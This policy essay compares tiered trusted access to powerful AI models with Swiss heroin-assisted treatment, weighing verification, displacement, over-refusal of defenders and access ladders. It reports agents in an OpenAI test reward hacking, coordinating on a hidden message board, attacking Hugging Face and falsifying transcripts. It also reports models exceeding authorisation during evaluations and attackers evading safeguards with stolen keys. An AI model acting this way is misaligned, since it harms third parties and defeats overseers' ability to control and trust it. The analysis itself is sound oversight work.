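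There is even less evidence in biology. Anthropic also blocked research that could have supported biological weapons, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. The concern is serious, but a blocked attempt does not show that the person could have made a weapon. In a randomised study of 153 people that Chan and colleagues cite, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. In another study they cite, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Someone misusing a chatbot may therefore get through the planning but still face difficult laboratory work.

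National and industry statistics can't isolate the effect of AI either. Pesoli and colleagues report that Google's threat analysts counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. A higher number in 2026 could mean that AI is helping attackers, but it could also mean that analysts found more of the attacks, perhaps with AI's help.

Breach statistics suggest a limit to what restrictions on exploit writing can achieve. In Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, 20% began with a software flaw and 22% with the abuse of login details. Most of the ShinyHunters affiliates' intrusions also began with stolen credentials. Even if an AI developer stopped its models from writing any exploits, customers could still use them to search a stolen database or plan another break-in.

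### Would verification have stopped these attackers?

Verification works best against people who simply lie about their job. In a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, attackers it suspected of working for a state told Claude they were employed by a legitimate security company. Making that claim is easier than producing an identity document, an employer who confirms the job and a client who has agreed to a security test.

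But a state can set up a real company with real employees, and some criminals could pass an honest background check because they have done legitimate security work. One member of the Chinese-speaking team had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

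OpenAI says it is taking extra steps to restrict Daybreak in high-risk countries. The restrictions might exclude some of these applicants, along with honest researchers in the same countries.

A background check would not have stopped the use of stolen keys, since their owners were genuine customers. The Russian-speaking attacker who targeted AI companies also had ways of getting past identity checks on other websites. Against attackers like these, a developer's ability to notice a sudden change in how an account behaves matters more than its identity checks.

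All of this is hypothetical, because the attackers used ordinary models that required no verification. Even perfect verification for restricted models would not have prevented these attacks. To prevent such attacks, developers would have to require verification for much more of what ordinary models do, or get better at stopping misuse without it.

### Do refused attackers go elsewhere?

An attacker who can't use a restricted model may instead use a generally available one, a competitor's model or an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. If that lag is six months, keeping a new capability from the public delays attackers who can run their own models by about six months, however well the developer guards it.

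OpenAI reported in February 2026 that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The French-speaking hacktivist used several models to check their findings against each other. A developer that bans such an attacker may therefore remove only one of their tools. Freely available software for running automated attacks makes switching models easier, because it includes much of the set-up that once took skill.

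This does not prove displacement, since people also use several models when nobody has refused them anything. To measure displacement, developers would have to track attackers after a ban. They already share intelligence about attackers, so they could check how often someone banned by one company starts using another's models within, say, a month. They would still miss attackers who had switched to running a model on their own computers.

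The attackers' behaviour suggests that open-weight models are not yet a full substitute. Criminals went to considerable trouble to steal access to Claude, and one tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased version. Much of this effort would have been pointless if a free download had been just as good, although stolen keys also let criminals use computing that somebody else pays for.

Developers no longer control many of the specialised AI tools for biology. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The makers of Evo 2, a model that works with DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability. A trusted access programme for chatbots can do little about someone who uses these tools instead, but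 it could still matter a great deal when someone needs a chatbot to explain how to use them.

### Blocked defenders

Tiered access can also disrupt legitimate work, whatever its effect on misuse. Vaughan (2026) collected complaints from users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, that its safeguards had interrupted ordinary software development, system administration and authorised security work. One user said that the checks on GPT-5.6 had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive work.

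Vaughan thinks that people whose normal work involves security vocabulary, such as security professionals, are the most likely to be blocked. This is plausible, but a list of complaints can't show it. People with no problems don't file complaints, and OpenAI may have been right to block some of the people who did.

When OpenAI introduced the checks, it expected them to affect only "a very small portion of traffic", according to its *Cyber Safety*. Its *Cybersecurity checks* says much the same about later models. OpenAI's account and the complaints could both be accurate. If security work made up 1% of all requests and the checks stopped 0.5% of all requests, they could be stopping half of the security work.

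OpenAI's tests give a better idea of what defenders lose without verification. The table shows how often two models completed requests for security work under standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue's safeguards.

| Work requested | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that proves a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
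| Simulated attacks to test a system's defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Defenders need proof that a flaw is exploitable to decide which flaws to fix first. Unverified defenders get almost no help with this proof, and even verified individuals were still waiting for the Blue version of Astra in late November. However, the figures come from test requests, and many defenders do routine work that the standard safeguards allow.

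OpenAI also admits that its checks on Astra may slow or stop legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when the model runs for a long time. It calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool" and gives this as a reason for expanding trusted access. Verification is therefore partly a remedy for the safeguards' mistakes. That is reasonable for a company with a security team, but less so for a programmer who has done nothing unusual and must now hand over an identity document.

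SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested whether the safeguarded models refused harmful biology requests and answered harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. If a developer received a million biology requests, 100 of them dangerous, then at these rates Astra would block about 17 more dangerous requests than Sol and about 37,000 more harmless ones.

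That could still be a good trade-off, because most people whose harmless question is blocked lose a few minutes, while a single pandemic could kill millions. The example's million requests are invented, but it shows how a safeguard can look accurate in a test and still mostly affect innocent people. Real error rates would also differ from those in the test, because test questions are not a random sample of what people ask.

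Governments can block defenders too. When the US restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to Mythos, although it was clearly a legitimate defender and had done nothing wrong. Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

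### The flaws that defenders fixed

The best evidence in favour of restricted access comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox and repaired them. It rated 180 of them highly serious. It fixed 423 security flaws in the browser that April, including those found by other means. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits from these repairs.

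Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Tests of Mythos also uncovered flaws in secret US government systems, according to *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026). After testing Astra on a well-protected operating system, OpenAI had the model write reports and proposed repairs, then sent them to the software's maintainers.

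It is hard to tell how much of this benefit to defenders came from restricted access. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them highly serious. Mythos found about 12 times as many, but Mozilla may also have searched for longer or with better tools. The number of repaired flaws also doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented, because attackers might never have discovered most of the flaws.

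Finding flaws is also only part of the work. Pesoli and colleagues break down the cost of each repaired flaw:

cost per accepted repair = (cost of generating reports + checking them + preparing repairs + reviewing and releasing them) ÷ number of genuine flaws

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $10,000, and 200 of them are genuine. Checking each report takes two hours at $100 an hour, or $200,000 in total. Preparing, reviewing and releasing each of the 200 repairs takes ten hours at the same rate, which adds another $200,000. Each repair therefore costs $2,050. Making the model free would lower that only to $2,000, while halving the checking time would save $500 per repair.

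This example uses invented figures, but it illustrates why Pesoli and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from finding flaws to repairing them. Mozilla has engineers who could handle hundreds of reports, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project in the evenings may be unable to keep up. A flood of AI-generated reports is partly a burden for that volunteer, and attackers can exploit each genuine flaw until the repair reaches users. Wider access to models would do more good if it came with money for repairs.

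### Do verified users take more risks?

Verified users might become careless because the company has approved them, or because they assume its monitors will catch any mistake. Nobody seems to have tested this. Evidence of such disinhibition would be, for example, users who started testing systems without permission only after they were approved. Astra's completing more simulated attacks with Blue's safeguards is not evidence of it, because the programme is meant to enable that work.

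OpenAI could study this because it has expanded the programme in phases. It could compare people approved early with similar applicants who were still waiting, and count how often people in each group did more to a system than its owner had authorised. It would have to apply the same detection methods to both groups. Otherwise, verified users might look more dangerous only because OpenAI watched them more closely, or safer only because its filters let more of their requests through.

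The closest available cases involve professional testers, who can get even more permissive access than verified users. On three occasions, Claude models being evaluated without cyber safeguards broke into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up let them reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, again without cyber safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to models that were too willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

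One can't attribute these incidents to disinhibition without knowing whether the testers took less care because they trusted the test environment, and how many similar tests went well. The first three incidents began with a configuration error, which people make whether or not they feel safe. The British case fits disinhibition better because the testers chose to allow internet access, but they may have done so simply because the test required it.

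They do show that admitted users can cause harm without meaning to. Safeguards that protect only the user don't help a company whose system the user attacks by mistake, so the company would be worse off if users became even slightly less careful. Pedestrians are in the same position in the dispute over car safety.

### Does a restricted tier speed up releases?

Restricted tiers might also make developers less cautious. Without one, a company with a dangerous new model has to withhold it, remove the dangerous capability or release it to everyone. With one, the company can also sell the model widely with strong safeguards and keep the most dangerous uses for approved customers. That may be safer than releasing the full model to everyone, but it may also lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

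The release of GPT-6 Astra can support either view. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing its Critical rating, although it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The system card counts trusted access among the safeguards that made the release acceptable. One reading is that the restricted tier helped OpenAI justify selling its most dangerous model so far, even as monitoring, another of its protections, was getting weaker.

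OpenAI's delays in developing and releasing Astra suggest, however, that it did not see its restricted tier as a reason to hurry. It had suspected for some time that Astra might be Critical, so the two days between the announcement and the release were not the whole safety review. OpenAI says it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one only on 28 August.

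However, OpenAI made some of the delays because of the Hugging Face incident, which had nothing to do with customers' access. The delays prove that OpenAI was willing to slow down, but it might have released Astra on a different date if there had been no restricted tier.

The effect on misuse also depends on how well the general version's safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests to prove that a flaw was exploitable when it ran with Blue's safeguards, and 2.4% when it ran with the standard ones. If that difference carried over to real attacks, attackers would need about 38 times as many attempts on the general version to get as much harmful help. A wide release multiplies the number of users by far more than that, though only a tiny share of them will attempt an attack. The estimate also assumes that attackers do not find a way around the safeguards. Four outside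 security companies looked for serious ways to do so before release and found none, but OpenAI's own searches found some, which it then tried to block.

Outside tests also give some idea of how much was at stake. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts achieved such attacks in their tests, so the two assessments differ somewhat on how close Astra was to the worst case.

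A similar dispute arose in February, when OpenAI launched its trusted access pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. The company released the model with unusually tight controls and delayed full access for software developers (Fortune, 2026). Five days later, Fortune (2026) covered a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against the model going rogue. The group said OpenAI's own policy required these safeguards for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

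If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI was careful about who could use the model but neglected a different danger. That would plausibly be a form of disinhibition, in which visible precautions against bad users make a release feel safer than it is. But companies also cut corners because they are rushing to beat competitors, and did so before tiered access existed.

Comparing release dates before and after a company introduces a restricted tier would not settle whether the tier affected them, because models and competition have changed so much over the same months. A similar developer without such a tier would be a better comparison. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an assessment by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now reserve their most capable cybersecurity models for vetted users, so none of the three can serve as that comparison. Internal documents might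 help more, if they record when each company planned to release a model and whether the plan changed once the company could restrict the riskiest uses to vetted users.

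## Which lessons carry over from heroin to AI?

The heroin clinics seem to offer AI developers a simple lesson: supervise people closely at first, then relax the supervision for those with a good record. This works for heroin under conditions that may not hold for AI:

- The patient uses up the dose, so nothing is left to pass on.
- The patient already buys heroin on the street, so a prescribed dose mostly replaces a more dangerous one.
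- The patient bears most of the risk and has a reason to be careful.
- Staff see the patient take the dose and can help if something goes wrong.
- The drug does nothing until somebody takes it.

### An answer outlasts the request

Revoking access achieves less in AI than in heroin treatment. A supervised dose is used up when the patient injects it, and a Swiss doctor who stops a patient's take-home doses ends most of the danger within a week. A developer who closes an account only prevents new answers. If the model has already written an exploit for a verified user, anyone who gets hold of it can still copy it, sell it and use it against thousands of computers.

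Some AI answers stay dangerous longer than others. An exploit loses most of its value once people have patched the software, but instructions for making a virus spread more easily could stay dangerous for decades.

Copying is an even bigger problem when the developer publishes the model itself, because people can then remove its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model therefore reveals little about the versions that other people make from it.

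### Most AI users have no street supply

To be prescribed heroin, Swiss patients must have been severely dependent for two years and have failed two other treatments, so the prescribed heroin is likely to replace street heroin. Few AI users are in a comparable position. A security engineer who can't get an exploit-writing model will usually do the work more slowly by hand, so access mostly adds a capability instead of replacing a dangerous source.

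The comparison fits attackers better, because some of them already have another supply. Someone who can run an open-weight model gains only what the restricted model does better. A restriction is most useful while no freely available model can do the same thing, and developers should reconsider it when one can.

Refusing AI users is also easier because they are not dependent the way heroin patients are. A patient who loses treatment may go into withdrawal or return to street heroin, while most AI users who are refused lose only time. Developers can therefore refuse access on weaker suspicion than a doctor would need to end treatment, but they should be more careful about refusing a hospital that is under cyberattack.

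The Swiss test of need carries over. A developer could ask applicants to show that the ordinary model has blocked legitimate work. OpenAI's published criteria for Daybreak do not include this test.

### The victim is usually a stranger

A heroin patient who misjudges a dose may die, but a careless AI user mostly endangers people who never agreed to the risk. This makes the Basel and Zurich studies less relevant to AI than the British methadone figures. The two Swiss studies mostly measured how patients fared, and an AI programme could do equally well by that standard while its users harmed other people. The British figures also include deaths among people who had not been prescribed the drug.

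Diverted methadone kills people one or a few at a time. The deaths show up in national statistics, so a government can respond before there are thousands. The worst misuse of AI might happen only once, with no smaller cases beforehand as a warning.

### Developers see the request but not the result

A nurse can check that the patient keeps breathing after a dose. An AI developer has a fuller record in some ways, because it can search months of requests for a pattern, but that record usually doesn't show what the user does with the answer.

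Developers could narrow this gap by keeping some work inside systems they control. A model could test an exploit on a copy of the software inside such a system, and the user would receive the findings but not the code. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for dangerous biological data. Researchers would run their programs in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them.

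This is the nearest AI equivalent of a supervised dose. Health researchers already use such environments to study patient records, so the idea is practical, though few people have trained large AI models in them. They suit analysis better than urgent repairs, because a security team eventually has to work on its own network.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

Unlike heroin, an AI agent acts by itself, running commands to carry out a task, and it can cause harm that its user never intended. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

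METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. However, they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that program. OpenAI's version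 did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% joined in.

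OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed". Better checks on customers would not have prevented them, because the user was OpenAI itself. A trusted access programme therefore has to consider the model and the task as well as the person, since an honest security engineer could set an agent an impossible task and leave it running unsupervised overnight.

The incident does not show how often this would happen with customers. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and the main model was an internal research model. But trusted access programmes also weaken safeguards, so the risk is relevant to them.

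The agents also falsified part of the record in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, for instance by appearing to run one command while running another. METR found only small tests of this technique but could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Heroin patients can hide tablets from nurses, but clinics don't have to protect their records from the drug itself. AI developers need logs that their agents cannot alter.

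People also missed warning signs. One OpenAI team saw agents use the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it acknowledged that trying not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgements. The main facts are still well supported, because OpenAI's own account also describes the message board and the break-in.

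### What is the AI equivalent of a take-home dose?

Patients use take-home doses out of the staff's sight. The closest AI equivalent is using a restricted model under zero data retention, where the developer keeps neither the requests nor the answers. The developer can still cut off access, but can't go back and check how the customer used the model.

Automated filters still check each exchange, but they can miss a danger spread across several exchanges. OpenAI's examples are people who repeatedly probe its safeguards or coordinate through several accounts, and an agent that continues after the user has told it to stop.

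A patient with a week's tablets has to come back for more, but someone who has a model's weights, the parameters that make it up, never needs the developer again and can make unlimited copies. Handing over the weights is more like giving the patient a laboratory that could produce heroin forever. Switzerland doesn't do this for even its most stable patients, so the good results with take-home tablets do not support releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

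AI customers want private use for some of the same reasons that patients want take-home doses. Close supervision makes the service hard to fit around the rest of their work. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses objected to Anthropic's storage rule because it made the models hard to use with sensitive information.

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded with systems that monitor data without the developer having to store readable copies. This resembles the Swiss rule that lets a clinic delegate doses to a care home or pharmacy. But unlike a care home, which supervises somebody else, a business customer would be helping to supervise itself, so it should not be able to switch off the monitoring or hide an alert from the developer.

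### A ladder based on the Swiss rules

The table adapts the Swiss rules to a model with strong cybersecurity skills that runs on the developer's computers. It is an illustration, and no developer uses exactly these steps.

| Step | Entry conditions | Limits | Checks | Grounds for revocation | Swiss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | An ordinary account | Standard safeguards | Automated screening | Clear misuse | Ordinary opioid treatment, without a federal patient licence |
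| Supervised individual | Aged 18 or over, proven identity, evidence that the standard model blocks legitimate work | Fewer refusals, for defensive work only | The developer stores requests and looks for patterns | Weak account security or an unexplained change in use | Patients need a licence, two failed treatments and supervised doses |
| Supervised organisation | A named person in charge, trained staff, permission from the owner of each target | Authorised attacks, in a closed test system where possible | Two people oversee any test on a live system | Missing permission or no qualified person in charge | Clinics and doctors need licences, and at least two staff must be present for injections |
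| Private use for up to seven days | Six months' supervised use without a break, good security, very low risk of misuse | One named project, without the most dangerous kinds of request | Automated monitoring, and contact twice a week | Any serious doubt | Stable patients can take home seven daily doses |
| Private use for up to a month | An especially good record and a specific need for privacy | One project with fixed dates | An outside body approves each case; monitoring and contact continue | Any serious doubt, or the need has ended | Federal officials can approve a month's doses for travel |

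A hospital recovering from a cyberattack might qualify for a month, because records of its unrepaired flaws would help the attacker. No level of access includes the model's weights.

The Swiss rule that doctors must stop take-home doses when in doubt carries over particularly well. A developer with doubts about a customer could likewise move them early from private to supervised use, without closing the account.

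The six-month wait is less useful for AI. It would screen out impatient criminals, but a foreign intelligence service could behave well for six months. AI models also change quickly. OpenAI released four specialised cybersecurity models between April and November 2026, so a customer might earn private access with one model and then use that access with a much more capable successor. Each new model should therefore have a period of supervised use before anyone uses it privately, however good the customer's record.

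A seven-day limit on take-home doses caps the number of tablets a patient can lose or sell, but an AI user might need only an hour to obtain a dangerous answer. The ladder therefore restricts both what customers can request in private and how long they can do so. Contact twice a week would help mainly if the team's leader had to explain what the team had tested and the developer compared this explanation with its automated alerts.

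OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red correspond roughly to the two supervised steps, but OpenAI arranges zero data retention separately. On this ladder, customers would have to earn private use through a period of supervised use.

Developers could immediately copy another Swiss requirement, regular public reporting. The Swiss Federal Council's ordinance requires the federal health office to publish a report on heroin-assisted treatment every two years. An AI developer could publish how many users it had verified, how often it had revoked access and how much misuse it had confirmed. It should do so at least twice a year because the models change so fast.

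### Sorting models, data and questions

Unlike the ladder, which sorts users, some proposals sort the AI systems. Toh and Jain's proposal, known as MAIAM, has three tiers. Learning systems have limited abilities, and anyone could use or download them anonymously. Exploration systems are for research and development, with identity checks that become stricter as the systems become more capable. Frontier systems are the most powerful, and only vetted organisations could use them. All use would be logged, and the organisations could not download the weights.

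An assessor would score each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its use and safety record. The highest score determines the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

A moderately capable agent that can act for long periods without approval would score 2 for capability and 3 for autonomy, which would put it in the frontier tier. The autonomy score is a useful addition to the ladder because, after the Hugging Face break-in, it would make little sense to give a trusted engineer the same freedom with a long-running agent as with a chatbot.

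But the same rule can be too strict. A simple program sold for aviation could fall into the frontier tier because of its field, even if it could do little damage. MAIAM also says little about how users could earn wider access over time. Toh and Jain want an independent body to define the tiers, but they acknowledge that the methods for evaluating AI systems are still young.

Bloomfield and colleagues would intervene earlier by restricting the data that developers use to train biology models. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

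| Level | Data, in simplified terms | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Logged and limited downloads |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses with pandemic potential reach new hosts or escape detection | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, in a trusted research environment |
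| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance and the strictest controls |

This approach could also affect open-weight models, because developers can't easily train a model on data they can't obtain. It would cover only new data, since a great deal is already public. It assumes that data on what a virus does is more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce, so the levels may need to change.

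One proposal for restricting data about dangerous pathogens would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, because researchers would need to share the data quickly. Switzerland similarly relaxed its rules during the pandemic by expanding take-home doses. Any system of graduated access to AI should probably have a similar emergency exception, with an end date so that it does not become permanent through neglect.

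A third approach sorts questions by who should get an answer. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote the 542 biology questions in *BioTIER* to test what general-purpose AI models refuse to answer. Models should not answer general users' questions about the most catastrophic risks, such as how to obtain a live dangerous pathogen, which make up 249 of the total. Another 149 concern research that could help or harm, and verified researchers should be able to ask these. Models should answer the remaining 144 for everyone.

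BioTIER could help developers test whether graduated access to biology capabilities works as intended. A verified virologist should get more answers than a member of the public, but neither should lose access to harmless information. Marshall and colleagues warn that people could exploit differences in what models refuse by asking several of them. This is a form of displacement, and one developer can't prevent it alone.

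### How one diversion can outweigh many small benefits

A programme can reduce frequent harms and still do more harm than good on average. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose that criminals would otherwise carry out 1,000 break-ins a year, each costing $100,000. Defenders in a trusted access programme prevent 400 of them, which saves $40 million a year. But the programme also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will divert the access and cause a $50 billion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is:

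0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

On average, the programme therefore does $10 million more harm than good each year. It would probably still look beneficial, because there is a 99% chance that ten years would pass without a disaster, and in that time it would prevent 4,000 break-ins.

The break-even risk is the yearly benefit divided by the cost of the disaster, which is $40 million ÷ $50 billion, or 1 in 1,250 a year. Experience alone could hardly show that the true risk was lower, because the rule of thumb used for the Basel patients would require about 3,750 years without a disaster. Heroin programmes face less of this problem because a large enough study could detect the deaths from diverted doses.

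Admitting fewer people might help. Suppose the programme has 10,000 users who contribute equally to the risk, but 1,000 of them maintain the most important software and prevent 320 of the 400 break-ins. Admitting only these 1,000 would reduce the benefit to $32 million a year and the expected cost of a disaster to $5 million, leaving a net benefit of $27 million a year.

Defenders may also prevent disasters. The original programme would break even if their repairs lowered the yearly chance of an equally large disaster from other attackers by 1 in 5,000. Refusing defenders access could therefore be more dangerous than granting it.

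Nobody knows the true probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them. With a disaster risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the original programme would be $35 million ahead. Developers should therefore judge a programme by more than the number of ordinary attacks it prevents. They should also investigate near misses, such as stolen verified accounts and agents that exceed their instructions, because these can reveal a serious weakness before anyone exploits it.

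### Fairness, privacy and concentrated power

Graduated access favours people with an employer, identity documents and time for paperwork. OpenAI does not accept applications from individuals for Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher may be unable to reach a higher level of access, however skilled and careful. Heroin-assisted treatment instead gives priority to people for whom other treatments have not worked, many of whom are poor. The Federal Office of Public Health's *Licence for the exceptional dispensing of up to one month's supply* (2023) is free of charge, as are the other Swiss licences for the treatment.

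Some unfairness is avoidable. Bloomfield and colleagues would guarantee researchers a quick decision and the right to appeal to a neutral body. They cite committees at the US National Institutes of Health that can take months to decide who may use genetic data, and whose decisions some scientists consider arbitrary. They also want public money for shared secure computing, so that small laboratories can comply.

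These measures would not help someone who doesn't belong to an institution. A university or a national cybersecurity agency could sponsor them, much as a licensed doctor applies on behalf of a heroin patient. The sponsor would have to know the applicant well enough to vouch for them. Some careful people would still lack access, which is easier to justify for the most dangerous capabilities than for routine defensive work.

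Monitoring also threatens privacy, since a thief could steal the stored requests. But developers can do some monitoring without reading them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden rise in downloads, access from an unexpected country, or unusual activity shortly before someone leaves a job. Honest people also travel and change jobs, so developers should ask users to explain these signs before penalizing them. Customers who reject any monitoring across requests could still use less dangerous models.

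The objection about power is harder to answer. Toh and Jain accept that their tiers would concentrate capability in fewer hands. They would reduce this by keeping the middle tier broad and giving outside researchers and auditors access to frontier systems. A company that chooses who gets its strongest model could favour business partners or punish critics. A government could do the same, and the US administration's selection of customers in June 2026 shows this is a practical concern.

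In Switzerland, the doctor applies for the licence, the canton can object and the federal office grants it, all under published criteria. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent board for pathogen data, partly because an agency that funds research may be too lenient with it. An AI developer has a similar conflict of interest when it judges a large customer's application. An outside body could set the criteria and hear appeals, while the developer handles routine applications.

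Even a fair system of customer tiers would not cover the developer, which has more access than any customer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, where no customer tier applied. Developers should therefore include their own high-risk tests in the graduated system, with a named person in charge, limits on what the agents can reach, records that the agents cannot change, and an outside body that can order a test to stop.
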